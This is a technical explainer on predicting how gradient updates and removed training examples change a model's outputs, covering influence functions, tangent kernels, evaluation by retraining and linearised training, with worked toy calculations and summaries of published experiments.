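# Predicting how a gradient update changes a model's outputs: influence functions, tangent kernels and linearised training

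## What is being predicted and the basic first-order formulas

Training data attribution connects a trained model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. It grew out of statistics, where researchers from the 1960s on studied how far a single unusual data point could shift a regression line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the field from there to neural networks. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results, which requires a full training run for every example. Many current methods avoid this retraining by using gradients, which ordinary training computes anyway. Gradients can also be used to predict how the next small training step will change a model's behaviour, including on inputs not used in that step.

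### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network computes its output f(x) from an input x and a list w of adjustable numbers, called its weights. A small image classifier may have a few hundred thousand weights, and a language model may have billions. Training needs a loss function, which turns the output on one example into a single number that is small when the output is right. For a numerical target y, a common choice is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². Language models are mostly trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word).

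The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list as long as w. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when one weight rises and the others stay put. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss on that example, provided the multiple is small enough. This subtraction is a gradient update:

w_new = w − η ∇L(z)

Here z = (x, y) is the training example and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and training takes thousands of steps or more.

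A gradient update on z also shifts the model's output on every other input that depends on the weights it changes, because a network doesn't have separate weights for each input. Often this is intended, since training is meant to improve the model on inputs outside the training set, but sometimes it is accidental.

### The one-step estimate

Take a second example z′ that was not in the step. Its loss is also a function of the weights, and near the current weights Taylor's theorem replaces that function with a straight line plus corrections. For a small weight change d,

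L(z′; w + d) ≈ L(z′; w) + ∇L(z′)·d + ½ dᵀH d

The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes curvature, that is, how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. (Here it is the Hessian of the loss on z′; influence functions use that of the training loss.) A first-order estimate drops the last term. Putting in the actual step, d = −η∇L(z), leaves

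change in L(z′) ≈ −η ∇L(z′)·∇L(z)

The product on the right is the gradient inner product. If it is positive, the step on z lowers the loss on z′, and if it is negative, the step raises it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds the attribution method TracIn on this formula by adding up the estimated loss reduction over all the steps that used z. The error of a single estimate is of order η², so halving the learning rate cuts it to about a quarter.

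The same algebra works for the output itself. With half squared error the chain rule gives ∇L(z) = (f(x) − y)∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output. The step then moves the weights by η(y − f(x))∇f(x), and the output on another input x′ changes by about

change in f(x′) ≈ η K(x′, x)(y − f(x)), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′)·∇f(x)

The factor y − f(x) is the residual, the model's remaining error on x. K is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as the matrix of these inner products over the training inputs, at the model's current weights. It is called "empirical" to distinguish it from an idealised kernel for infinitely wide networks. When K(x′, x) is large and positive, a step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′.

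For squared error, both formulas contain this coupling, because ∇L(z′)·∇L(z) equals (f(x′) − y′)(f(x) − y)K(x′, x). An example that the model already fits has a residual near zero, so its gradient is also near zero, however much it contributed earlier in training.

### A model with two weights

We can work through these formulas by hand for the model f(x) = a·b·x, with weights a = b = 1 and one gradient step on the example x = 1, y = 2. The output on this example is 1, so the residual is 1. The output gradient at any x is (b·x, a·x), which here is (x, x), so K(1, 1) = 2 and K(3, 1) = 6.

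At learning rate 0.1, the formula predicts that the output at x = 3 will rise by 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.60. The loss gradient is (−1, −1), so the actual step moves both weights to 1.1, and f(3) becomes 1.1 × 1.1 × 3 = 3.63, a rise of 0.63. At learning rate 0.5, the predicted rise is 3.0, but the weights move to 1.5 and f(3) becomes 6.75, a rise of 3.75. The prediction is too low by exactly 3η² because the output depends on the product of the weights, and the first-order formula omits the product of their changes. This error is about 5% of the true change at the smaller learning rate and 20% at the larger one.

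The loss estimate becomes inaccurate sooner. Suppose the right answer at x = 3 is 6, so the initial loss there is 4.5. The gradient inner product is 18, so at learning rate 0.5 the first-order formula predicts that the loss will drop by 9, to −4.5, but a squared error can't be negative. Adding the Hessian term improves the estimate but doesn't make it accurate.

| After one step on x = 1, y = 2 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
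|---|---|---|
| Output change at x = 3, predicted | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Output change at x = 3, true | 0.63 | 3.75 |
| Loss change at x = 3, y = 6, first order | −1.80 | −9.00 |
| Loss change with the Hessian term | −1.71 | −6.75 |
| Loss change, true | −1.69 | −4.22 |
| K(1, 1) after the step (2 before) | 2.42 | 4.50 |

The last row matters most for longer runs, because the kernel depends on the weights and so changes with each step. After one step at the smaller learning rate, K(1, 1) goes from 2 to 2.42 and K(3, 1) from 6 to 7.26. If we keep the old kernel for a second step of 0.1, the predicted total change at x = 3 is 1.08, against a true 1.23. The error grows from 0.03 after one step to about 0.15 after two. If we instead remeasure the kernel and the residual before the second step, the estimate for that step alone is 0.57, against a true 0.60. Remeasuring keeps each estimate local, but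 it requires the intermediate weights, which aren't available for a forecast made before training.

The toy model is the width-one case of a network that Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) solved exactly for a target of zero in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. The terms for the output's curvature and the kernel's change carry a factor 1/n, where n is the width of the hidden layer. In a very wide network those terms almost vanish and the kernel barely changes, as long as the learning rate is below 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue. For the toy model that limit would be 1. At a rate of 0.5 the estimate is still off by a fifth, because at width one the factor 1/n does not shrink the corrections.

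### The estimate on real networks

A one-step estimate is easy to check by taking the step and measuring the actual change. Pruthi and colleagues did this for 100 random test images over the course of training, using a network with 240,000 weights trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Predicted and actual loss changes had a correlation of 0.978. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found a relative error generally under 10% for the first-order formula and under 4% with the Hessian term.

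*LCA* (2019), which divides each change in the training loss among the individual weights, is less favourable to the first-order estimate, finding it often inaccurate because of curvature. It instead averages gradients from the start, middle and end of each step. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because estimates that are all too large by the same factor can still correlate highly with the actual changes and be good enough to rank the effects of single steps. *LCA* needed estimates accurate enough to add up over a whole run with a cumulative error under 1%.

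The formula also assumes that a step follows the gradient, but most large models train with Adam, which rescales each weight's step using a running record of past gradients. Pruthi and colleagues warned that the formula has to change in such cases. The inner product between the gradient on z′ and the step the optimiser actually takes remains valid. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam whose scores correlate above 0.99 with the true contributions of training examples. For the plain gradient inner product, the paper reports a correlation of about 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another, so using the wrong formula seems to reduce accuracy, but it is less clear by how much.

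### Different targets for a prediction

A score that correctly predicts the change from one gradient step can be wrong for other quantities a person may want to forecast.

The leave-one-out effect is the change in a model's output when one training example is removed and the model is retrained. Influence functions estimate this change with a derivative instead of a second training run. Suppose the toy model's dataset consists of two copies of the example x = 1, y = 2. Training to zero loss gives a·b = 2 and f(3) = 6. Removing one copy and retraining gives the same result, so the leave-one-out effect of each copy is zero. Removing both leaves nothing to train on, so f(3) stays at its initial value of 3.

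Removing a group is therefore a separate prediction target. The two copies' individual effects sum to zero, but their joint effect is 3. Hammoudeh and Lowd report the same pattern from the literature on real models, where related examples tend to act together and their joint effect can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. Pruthi and colleagues use near-copies to argue for tracing the training run instead of considering a hypothetical deletion. Their method, TracIn, divides the loss reduction that occurred during training among the examples, so both copies receive credit. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes this as a question of credit assignment, as opposed to a counterfactual one. The appropriate question depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to delete a file needs the counterfactual effect, while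 someone asking where a behaviour came from may be better served by credit assignment.

Another target is the effect of a whole fine-tuning run, which further trains an already trained model on a smaller dataset. The forecast compares the model before and after the run, and doesn't require removing any data. As in the two-step calculation, the difficulty is that each step changes the kernel used to forecast the next one.

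Any target that involves retraining must also specify how to treat randomness. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the same dataset produces a different model each time. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes two questions. Most attribution methods estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average over that randomness. Someone investigating a particular model wants to know how that model would have turned out with different training data, which is a meaningful question once the starting weights and data order are fixed.

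### Scoring predictions against retraining

Measuring thousands of leave-one-out effects by retraining is out of reach for most models, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes, and a single deletion often changes less than a new random seed does. Researchers therefore remove many examples at once. The usual yardstick is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which goes back to work by Park and colleagues in 2023. The procedure runs as follows:

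1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a chosen test input, the query.
3. Predict the same output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and recorded outputs, that is, the correlation of their ranks, and average it over queries.

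A score of 1 means that the method ranks the retrained models correctly, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Because only ranks count, a method can have a high LDS even if its forecasts are wrong by a factor of a thousand. LDS is also limited because it tests forecasts made by adding up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different functions of the subset can share the same individual scores, and the LDS of those scores doesn't distinguish between them. In the toy dataset with two copies, no pair of fixed scores can represent the fact that either copy is enough on its own.

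Training noise pulls the measured score down as well. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define the target as the expected output over training randomness, which evaluators can only approximate by averaging R retrainings per subset. If ν is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, the measured correlation is

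measured = true / √(1 + ν/R)

They derive this for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and show that the rank version behaves nearly the same way. They estimate ν at 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image network, on the CIFAR-10 image set. The formula then implies that a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with the common choice of five. For the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset, ν is 0.19 and the ceiling with a single retraining is about 0.92. So an LDS of 0.4 can be respectable in one experiment and poor in another, and comparing raw scores across papers is risky unless the number of retrainings is known. Using a hundred subsets with five seeds each also requires five hundred training runs.

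### Prediction and retrieval

The LDS tests whether the score predicts the result of retraining. Many users instead want a list with the responsible examples at the top. This is a retrieval task, and testing it requires knowing in advance which examples are responsible. Pruthi and colleagues therefore changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the images by each image's score on its own loss. TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of the ranking, while the two rival methods placed fewer than half there. A common measure of retrieval is Recall@N, the share of the N responsible examples that appear among the N highest-ranked.

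The two copies in the toy dataset show that a method can predict well but retrieve badly. A perfect predictor of leave-one-out effects correctly gives each copy a score of zero. An irrelevant example would get the same score, which would count as a failure in a retrieval test.

A method can also find the training passages that state a fact without measuring their influence on a model. BM25, a decades-old search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. It uses no model, so its rankings can't reflect what any particular model learned. Yet *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a 2024 paper on an 8-billion-parameter model, reports that BM25 found the passages that state a given fact better than the paper's best gradient method did. One reason it gives is that passages that don't state the fact can still influence the model's answer.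 A method that correctly ranks such passages as influential may therefore score worse on this test.

Some failures, though, are defects of the gradient score itself. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact, and varied the number of documents per fact. On one of their two tasks, going from 1 to 50 documents per fact cut the Recall@N of TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The recall of EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. This happens partly because the gradient shrinks as the model fits an example. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for a token carries a factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so the words that state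 a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score. Using a loss without that factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

Studies also differ in what they mean by retrieval. *LoRIF* (2026) tests one attribution method against retraining, against the effect of an extra training update, and for the usefulness of its top result. In the usefulness test, a language model rated the top example's relevance from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.04 for a 7-billion-parameter model. A relevant example is useful to a human reader, but it may not have caused the output.

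### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from its training data and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. For example, an image classifier might label pictures correctly unless they have a small yellow square in one corner, in which case it labels them "truck". A poisoned example is a training example that someone adds to implant a backdoor or other unwanted behaviour. Here it would be a picture of a dog or a ship with the yellow square added and the label "truck".

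Backdoors suit retrieval tests because the experimenter knows exactly which training examples were poisoned. They can also raise the problem of the two copies again. If 200 pictures carry the yellow square and one is deleted, the model can still learn the same association from the other 199. Each picture's leave-one-out effect may therefore be close to zero, even though the 200 together are the only cause of the backdoor.

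## Removing one training example from an image classifier

The standard tool for estimating a leave-one-out effect comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't ruin. In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel published *The influence curve and its role in robust estimation*. His influence curve is a derivative that measures how fast an estimate changes as the share ε of extra data at the value x mixed into a dataset grows from zero.

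The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. Mixing in a share ε at 10 changes the mean to (1 − ε)·4 + ε·10 = 4 + 6ε, so the curve's height at 10 is 6. For a mean, the height at x is x minus the mean, which has no upper limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that one outlier can therefore move a least-squares regression fit arbitrarily far. But the median of these four numbers stays at 2.5 even if the 10 becomes 1,000.

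*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this kind of derivative to modern machine learning and started a dispute about neural networks that lasted several years. Its experiments used small models, mostly image classifiers, and are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods for large models start from the same formula.

### Deriving the influence function

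Let R(w) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let ŵ be the weights that minimise it. The derivation has five steps:

1. Reweight one example. Add ε L(z; w) to R(w), and let w(ε) be the weights that minimise the sum. Setting ε = 0 gives the trained model. Setting ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which removes z.
2. Write down the optimality condition. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(w(ε)) + ε ∇L(z; w(ε)) = 0.
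3. Differentiate this condition with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term gives H dw/dε, where H is the Hessian of R at ŵ. The second gives ∇L(z), because everything still multiplied by ε vanishes.
4. Solve for the derivative: dw/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z).
5. Apply the chain rule to the loss on a test example z′: dL(z′)/dε = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Removing z means moving ε from 0 to −1/n, so the estimate is

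change in L(z′) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Apart from the factor 1/n, this is the gradient inner product with H⁻¹ between the two gradients. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Removing z moves the weights much further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply.

Koh and Liang showed the importance of H⁻¹ using logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every training image of a 1 appears to hurt, only because pixel values are never negative. Including H⁻¹ shows that many of the training 7s also hurt.

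### The mean as a worked example

We can treat the mean as a model with a single weight w, which predicts w for every example and is trained with half squared error. On the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the trained weight is 4 and H is 1. The loss gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the estimated change in w from removing it is (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

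For this model, the reweighted problem has the exact solution w(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). Its slope at ε = 0 is 6, which matches the influence curve, and its value at ε = −1/4 is 2. The denominator 1 + ε is the curvature of the reweighted loss. Removing one of the four examples reduces that curvature by a quarter, so w moves further than the estimate predicts, because the estimate uses the original curvature. The true change is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/n), or n/(n − 1), which is 4/3 here and would be about 1.00002 with 55,000 examples.

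For a mean, this factor is the same for every example, so the estimates rank the examples correctly. In least-squares regression with several weights, it becomes 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its inputs are. Even in a large dataset, the true effect of removing an example with very unusual inputs can be much larger than the estimate.

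The chain rule adds a second approximation. Suppose the test value is 5. Removing the 10 raises the test loss from 0.5 to 4.5, a rise of 4, but the formula predicts only 1.5. Even with the correct weight change of −2, it would predict a rise of only 2, because the test loss is also curved.

The derivation assumes that the weights exactly minimise the training loss, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that its Hessian H has only positive eigenvalues. Neural networks rarely meet all three conditions. In the two-weight model f(x) = a·b·x from the previous section, any pair with a·b = 2 fits the data perfectly. The loss is flat along that curve, so H has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse.

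### Damping and the inverse-Hessian product

The usual repair is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds a small number λ to every eigenvalue of H. In a direction with curvature c, the estimate then multiplies the gradient by 1/(c + λ) instead of 1/c. With λ = 0.01, this multiplier hardly changes where the curvature is 1, but drops from 10,000 to about 99 where the curvature is 0.0001. Damping also makes negative eigenvalues positive, provided λ is larger than the absolute value of the most negative one.

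Adding λ to the curvature is also equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained weights. A damped estimate therefore predicts the result of retraining with that penalty.

The other obstacle is the size of H, which has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. For a network with 25 million weights, H would have more than 600 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it. The formula needs only the vector H⁻¹∇L(z′), which they computed once for each test example. They then took its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Both of their methods for finding this vector use H only in products with other vectors, and each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

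Conjugate gradients, the slower method, finds H⁻¹v by minimising ½tᵀHt − vᵀt over t. The faster method, often called LiSSA, uses the series H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + … and estimates H from a randomly drawn training example at each step. For a single curvature of 0.5, the partial sums are 1, 1.5, 1.75, …, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. The series converges slowly where the curvature is close to zero and diverges where it is negative, so networks need damping here too.

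### Early agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang first checked the formula where its assumptions hold. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 weights on 55,000 MNIST digits, with a penalty on large weights that makes the loss strictly convex. They chose the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, then retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimated changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes. The random-sampling method was also accurate, although its ten repeats of 5,000 steps drew fewer examples in total than the dataset contains.

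They then trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. The network had 2,616 weights. It had still not converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they set λ = 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

In this second test, retraining continued from the trained weights for 30,000 steps with one image missing. The model had not converged, so part of each measured change came from the extra training. Koh and Liang analysed this effect for a single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. To first order, the change from such a step is the sum of a constant that doesn't depend on the removed example and a term proportional to that example's influence. A constant shift doesn't affect a correlation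 across examples, so unfinished training need not invalidate the test, although 30,000 random steps only loosely resemble one Newton step.

Influence estimates failed more clearly for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. This loss is made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. It has no second derivative at the corner, and elsewhere its second derivative is zero, however close an example is to the corner. As a result, the estimates were far too large. When Koh and Liang computed influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

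They also flipped 10% of the spam labels in a set of 4,147 training emails, then ranked the emails by self-influence, the estimated change in an email's loss if that email were removed from training. Checking emails in this order would find the flipped labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random. A separate model of hospital readmission misjudged many children because its 20,000 training patients included only four children, three of whom had returned to hospital. For one misjudged child, those four were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Both models were logistic regressions, so these successes are little evidence of how well the method works on deep networks.

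Koh and Liang used influence estimates to plan a change to the training data instead of explaining a model. They retrained only the last layer of a large image network, which is again close to logistic regression, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. For each of the 591 test pictures that the model had classified correctly, they used the derivative of influence with respect to the pixels to alter a single training picture imperceptibly, then retrained. This flipped the prediction on 335 of the test pictures.

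### Deeper networks

The evidence for deep networks thus rested largely on one model with 2,616 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a range of other networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They started with networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. These networks are small enough that the Hessian can be computed and inverted exactly, so any errors could not come from an approximate solver.

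Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights during training, had a large effect. It adds positive curvature in every direction and, unlike damping, changes the trained model as well as the estimate. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and estimates were considerably less accurate for a network eight layers deep than for a shallow one. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggested that stronger curvature makes the first-order approximation less accurate.

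They then tested standard image networks, using the MNIST digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For each network, they took the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, removed them one at a time, and continued training from the trained weights for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives their rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss. The numbers in the VGG and ResNet names are layer counts.

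| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST with weight decay, the correlation falls steadily from the small network to ResNet-50. The results are less consistent on CIFAR-10, where VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all had higher correlations without weight decay. With only 40 images, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

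The choice of examples mattered about as much as the architecture. For LeNet on MNIST with weight decay, switching from the highest-loss test image to one with median loss cut the rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. On the small convolutional network, estimates were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for images at the 30th percentile of influence. Koh and Liang's 0.86 also came from the most influential images, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the training set.

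Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a ResNet-50 of 25.5 million weights. For two random test images, the correlations were below 0.15. A control experiment makes this result hard to interpret. When they trained the model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Extra training alone can therefore change the test loss by more than removing one image in 1.2 million does. They suggested removing groups of images instead, but their preliminary group tests with ResNet-18 on MNIST gave correlations of 0.01 to 0.21.

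### Repeating the tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues reran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and attributed the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. Models with weight decay again did better than models without it.

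Unlike the original study, Epifano and colleagues computed gradients for the last layer only and retrained only that layer. With the other layers fixed and a cross-entropy loss, the remaining problem is logistic regression on fixed inputs, which is convex, so the formula should work at any depth. Their failure to find a depth effect is therefore weak evidence about networks in which every layer changes. The two groups agree about larger models. On MNIST, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network, and the estimates became much less accurate as the number of weights grew.

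They also criticised these tests for using rank correlation, which can be the same for good and poor estimates. In one example, two models both had a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the estimated and actual loss changes differed only in scale for the first model and differed considerably for the second. The LDS also relies on rank correlation, so it has the same limitation.

They also criticised continuing from trained weights as a substitute for retraining. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during this extra training. On MNIST it jumped sharply, which they took as a sign that the model had left the minimum around which the estimate was computed. They concluded that the usual tests can't show that influence functions fail. The same reasoning also rules out using those tests as evidence that influence functions work on large networks.

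### Five sources of the gap

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) had already proposed an explanation for the disagreement in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They went from ordinary retraining to the influence estimate through a series of training problems, making one change at each step, and measured how much each change affected the network's outputs.

Retraining without an example can start from the original initial weights (a cold start) or continue from the trained ones (a warm start), and the results can differ. Suppose a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained from weights (0, 0) on example A, with inputs (1, 0) and target 1, and example B, with inputs (0, 1) and target 1. Training reaches (1, 1). Without B, w₂ receives no gradient, so a cold start ends at (1, 0) and a warm start stays at (1, 1). The influence estimate for B is zero, which matches the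 warm start. Zero is also the correct derivative with respect to B's weight in the training loss, since full training would still reach (1, 1) if B had a thousandth of its weight. The result changes only when B is removed completely and training starts cold.

The proximity gap arises because damping penalises distance from the trained weights and ordinary retraining doesn't. The non-convergence gap comes from stopping training early. Suppose training the one-weight model on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped with the weight at 3, before it reached 4. Removing the 10 and training to the end takes the weight to 2, an apparent change of −1. But further training on all four numbers would have taken it to 4, so the effect of removing the 10 is −2.

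Linearisation error comes from approximating the true response to removing an example with a straight line; the factor n/(n − 1) is an example of this error. Solver error comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian product.

Bae and colleagues measured all five by removing 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. They gave each size as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training set. Three of their models show the range:

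| Source of the gap | Two-hidden-layer network, MNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 0.208 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Proximity | 0.006 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence | 0.211 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
| Linearisation | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
| Solver | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression, all five terms were zero to three decimal places. For the two image networks, the linearisation and solver errors were tiny compared with the warm-start and non-convergence gaps. The linearisation error was not negligible in the language model, a small transformer trained on newspaper text, where it was between a twelfth and a sixth of each of the three larger gaps.

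A small linearisation error in this table is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing one example in thousands hardly moves a damped model. The true response and its linear approximation both stay near the starting point, so they are also near each other. The estimates need to track the differences between examples, and to test this, Bae and colleagues needed a target to compare the estimates with.

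### The proximal Bregman response function

They called this target the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained weights w_s, whether or not training has converged, and finds the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(w, xᵢ), f(w_s, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z; w) + (λ/2)‖w − w_s‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its linear approximation at the current output. For half squared error, it is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to their current values. The second favours a higher loss on the removed example z, and the third is the damping penalty. With the old outputs as targets, the current weights already minimise the first and third terms, so these terms don't train the model further.

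In the one-weight model that stopped at 3, the PBRF without damping moves the weight to about 0.67, a change of −2.33. The influence estimate is −7/4, or −1.75, which differs by the same factor of 4/3 as before. That factor approaches 1 as the dataset grows. The true effect of the removal, −2, depends on the distance from 10 to the optimum at 4, while the PBRF depends on the distance from 10 to the stopping point at 3, a difference that more data doesn't remove.

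For a network, the first-order approximation of the PBRF is exactly the damped influence estimate with the Gauss–Newton Hessian in place of the Hessian. The Gauss–Newton Hessian keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but drops the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights. For the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues, so adding λI makes it invertible for any positive λ.

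On five image networks trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of cold-start retraining was between −0.08 and 0.12. It ranged from −0.51 to 0.58 for warm-start retraining and from 0.52 to 0.99 for the PBRF. The lowest PBRF value, 0.52, was for LeNet, even though its ordinary correlation was 0.93. A few examples with large effects can cause such a gap.

The warm-start gap can't explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues reported, because they too continued from the trained weights. They also found that starting from scratch made little difference. The two groups chose examples differently, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Basu and colleagues removed the training images with the largest estimated influence, for which they had found the estimates most reliable, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones.

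Another experiment by Bae and colleagues helps show how much of the mismatch comes from unfinished training. They continued training twice from the same weights, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the results. On four datasets, the rank correlation between this difference and the influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary warm-start retraining. Subtracting the effect of extra training therefore restores much of the agreement without replacing the training labels with the model's own outputs, although these tests used only small fully connected networks.

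They also varied the training conditions on one such network. Wider layers reduced the linearisation error. This is compatible with the finding that width lowered the correlation with retraining on Iris, because that correlation also reflects other gaps. More weight decay reduced every gap. More damping reduced linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it made the calculation more accurate while moving its target further from ordinary retraining. Removing more of the data at once sharply increased the linearisation error, so forecasts of the effect of deleting a large group may be less accurate.

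### What the new target rescues and gives up

Researchers can check an influence estimate against the PBRF. If the two disagree, the error comes from the linearisation or the solver, whereas disagreement with retraining may have other causes. A better solver can therefore be judged by how much closer its estimates are to the PBRF. EK-FAC, which later made influence calculations possible for language models, is one such solver.

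Self-influence scores can also help find mislabelled training images. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a small MNIST training set and ranked the images by self-influence under the PBRF. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and ranking by influence functions worked about as well. A mislabelled digit stands out because its label conflicts with those of similar training images. Poisoned images reinforce one another, so detecting them needs to be tested separately.

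This gives up the original aim of predicting the model that results from deleting a photograph and retraining from scratch (a cold start). On these networks, the estimates were close to useless for that purpose. Bae and colleagues regard this as acceptable because common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled data, don't depend on exact retraining. Decisions about deletion do, however, and other researchers later computed exact derivatives through the training run itself.

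The PBRF also uses the same trained weights and the same damping λ as the estimate it is used to check, so changing λ changes both the estimate and the correct answer. A correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF shows that the estimate is accurate for a small, penalised adjustment of one trained model. How closely that adjustment resembles a model trained without the example has to be measured separately, and on the networks in these studies the resemblance was poor.

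## Replacing training with a linear model: wide networks and fine-tuned language models

The first-order expansion behind influence functions can also replace an entire training run. We expand the network once, around its starting weights w₀, and train the expansion in place of the network:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

This linearised model is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, because the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) can depend nonlinearly on x. With squared error, training it is ordinary linear regression in which each input's features are the entries of its gradient. Linear regression has an exact solution, so we can calculate the linearised model's output on a new input after any amount of training without actually training it. The result also describes the real network if the weights stay close enough to w₀ for the expansion to hold.

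### A formula for the output after training

Suppose there is one training example x, with residual r, and that training takes many small steps. By the one-step formula, each step changes the output on x by ηK(x, x) times the current residual. If the kernel never changes, the residual after t steps is close to r·e^(−ηK(x, x)t). Adding up the changes on another input x′ over the same steps gives

change in f(x′) = [K(x′, x) / K(x, x)] · (1 − e^(−ηK(x, x)t)) · r

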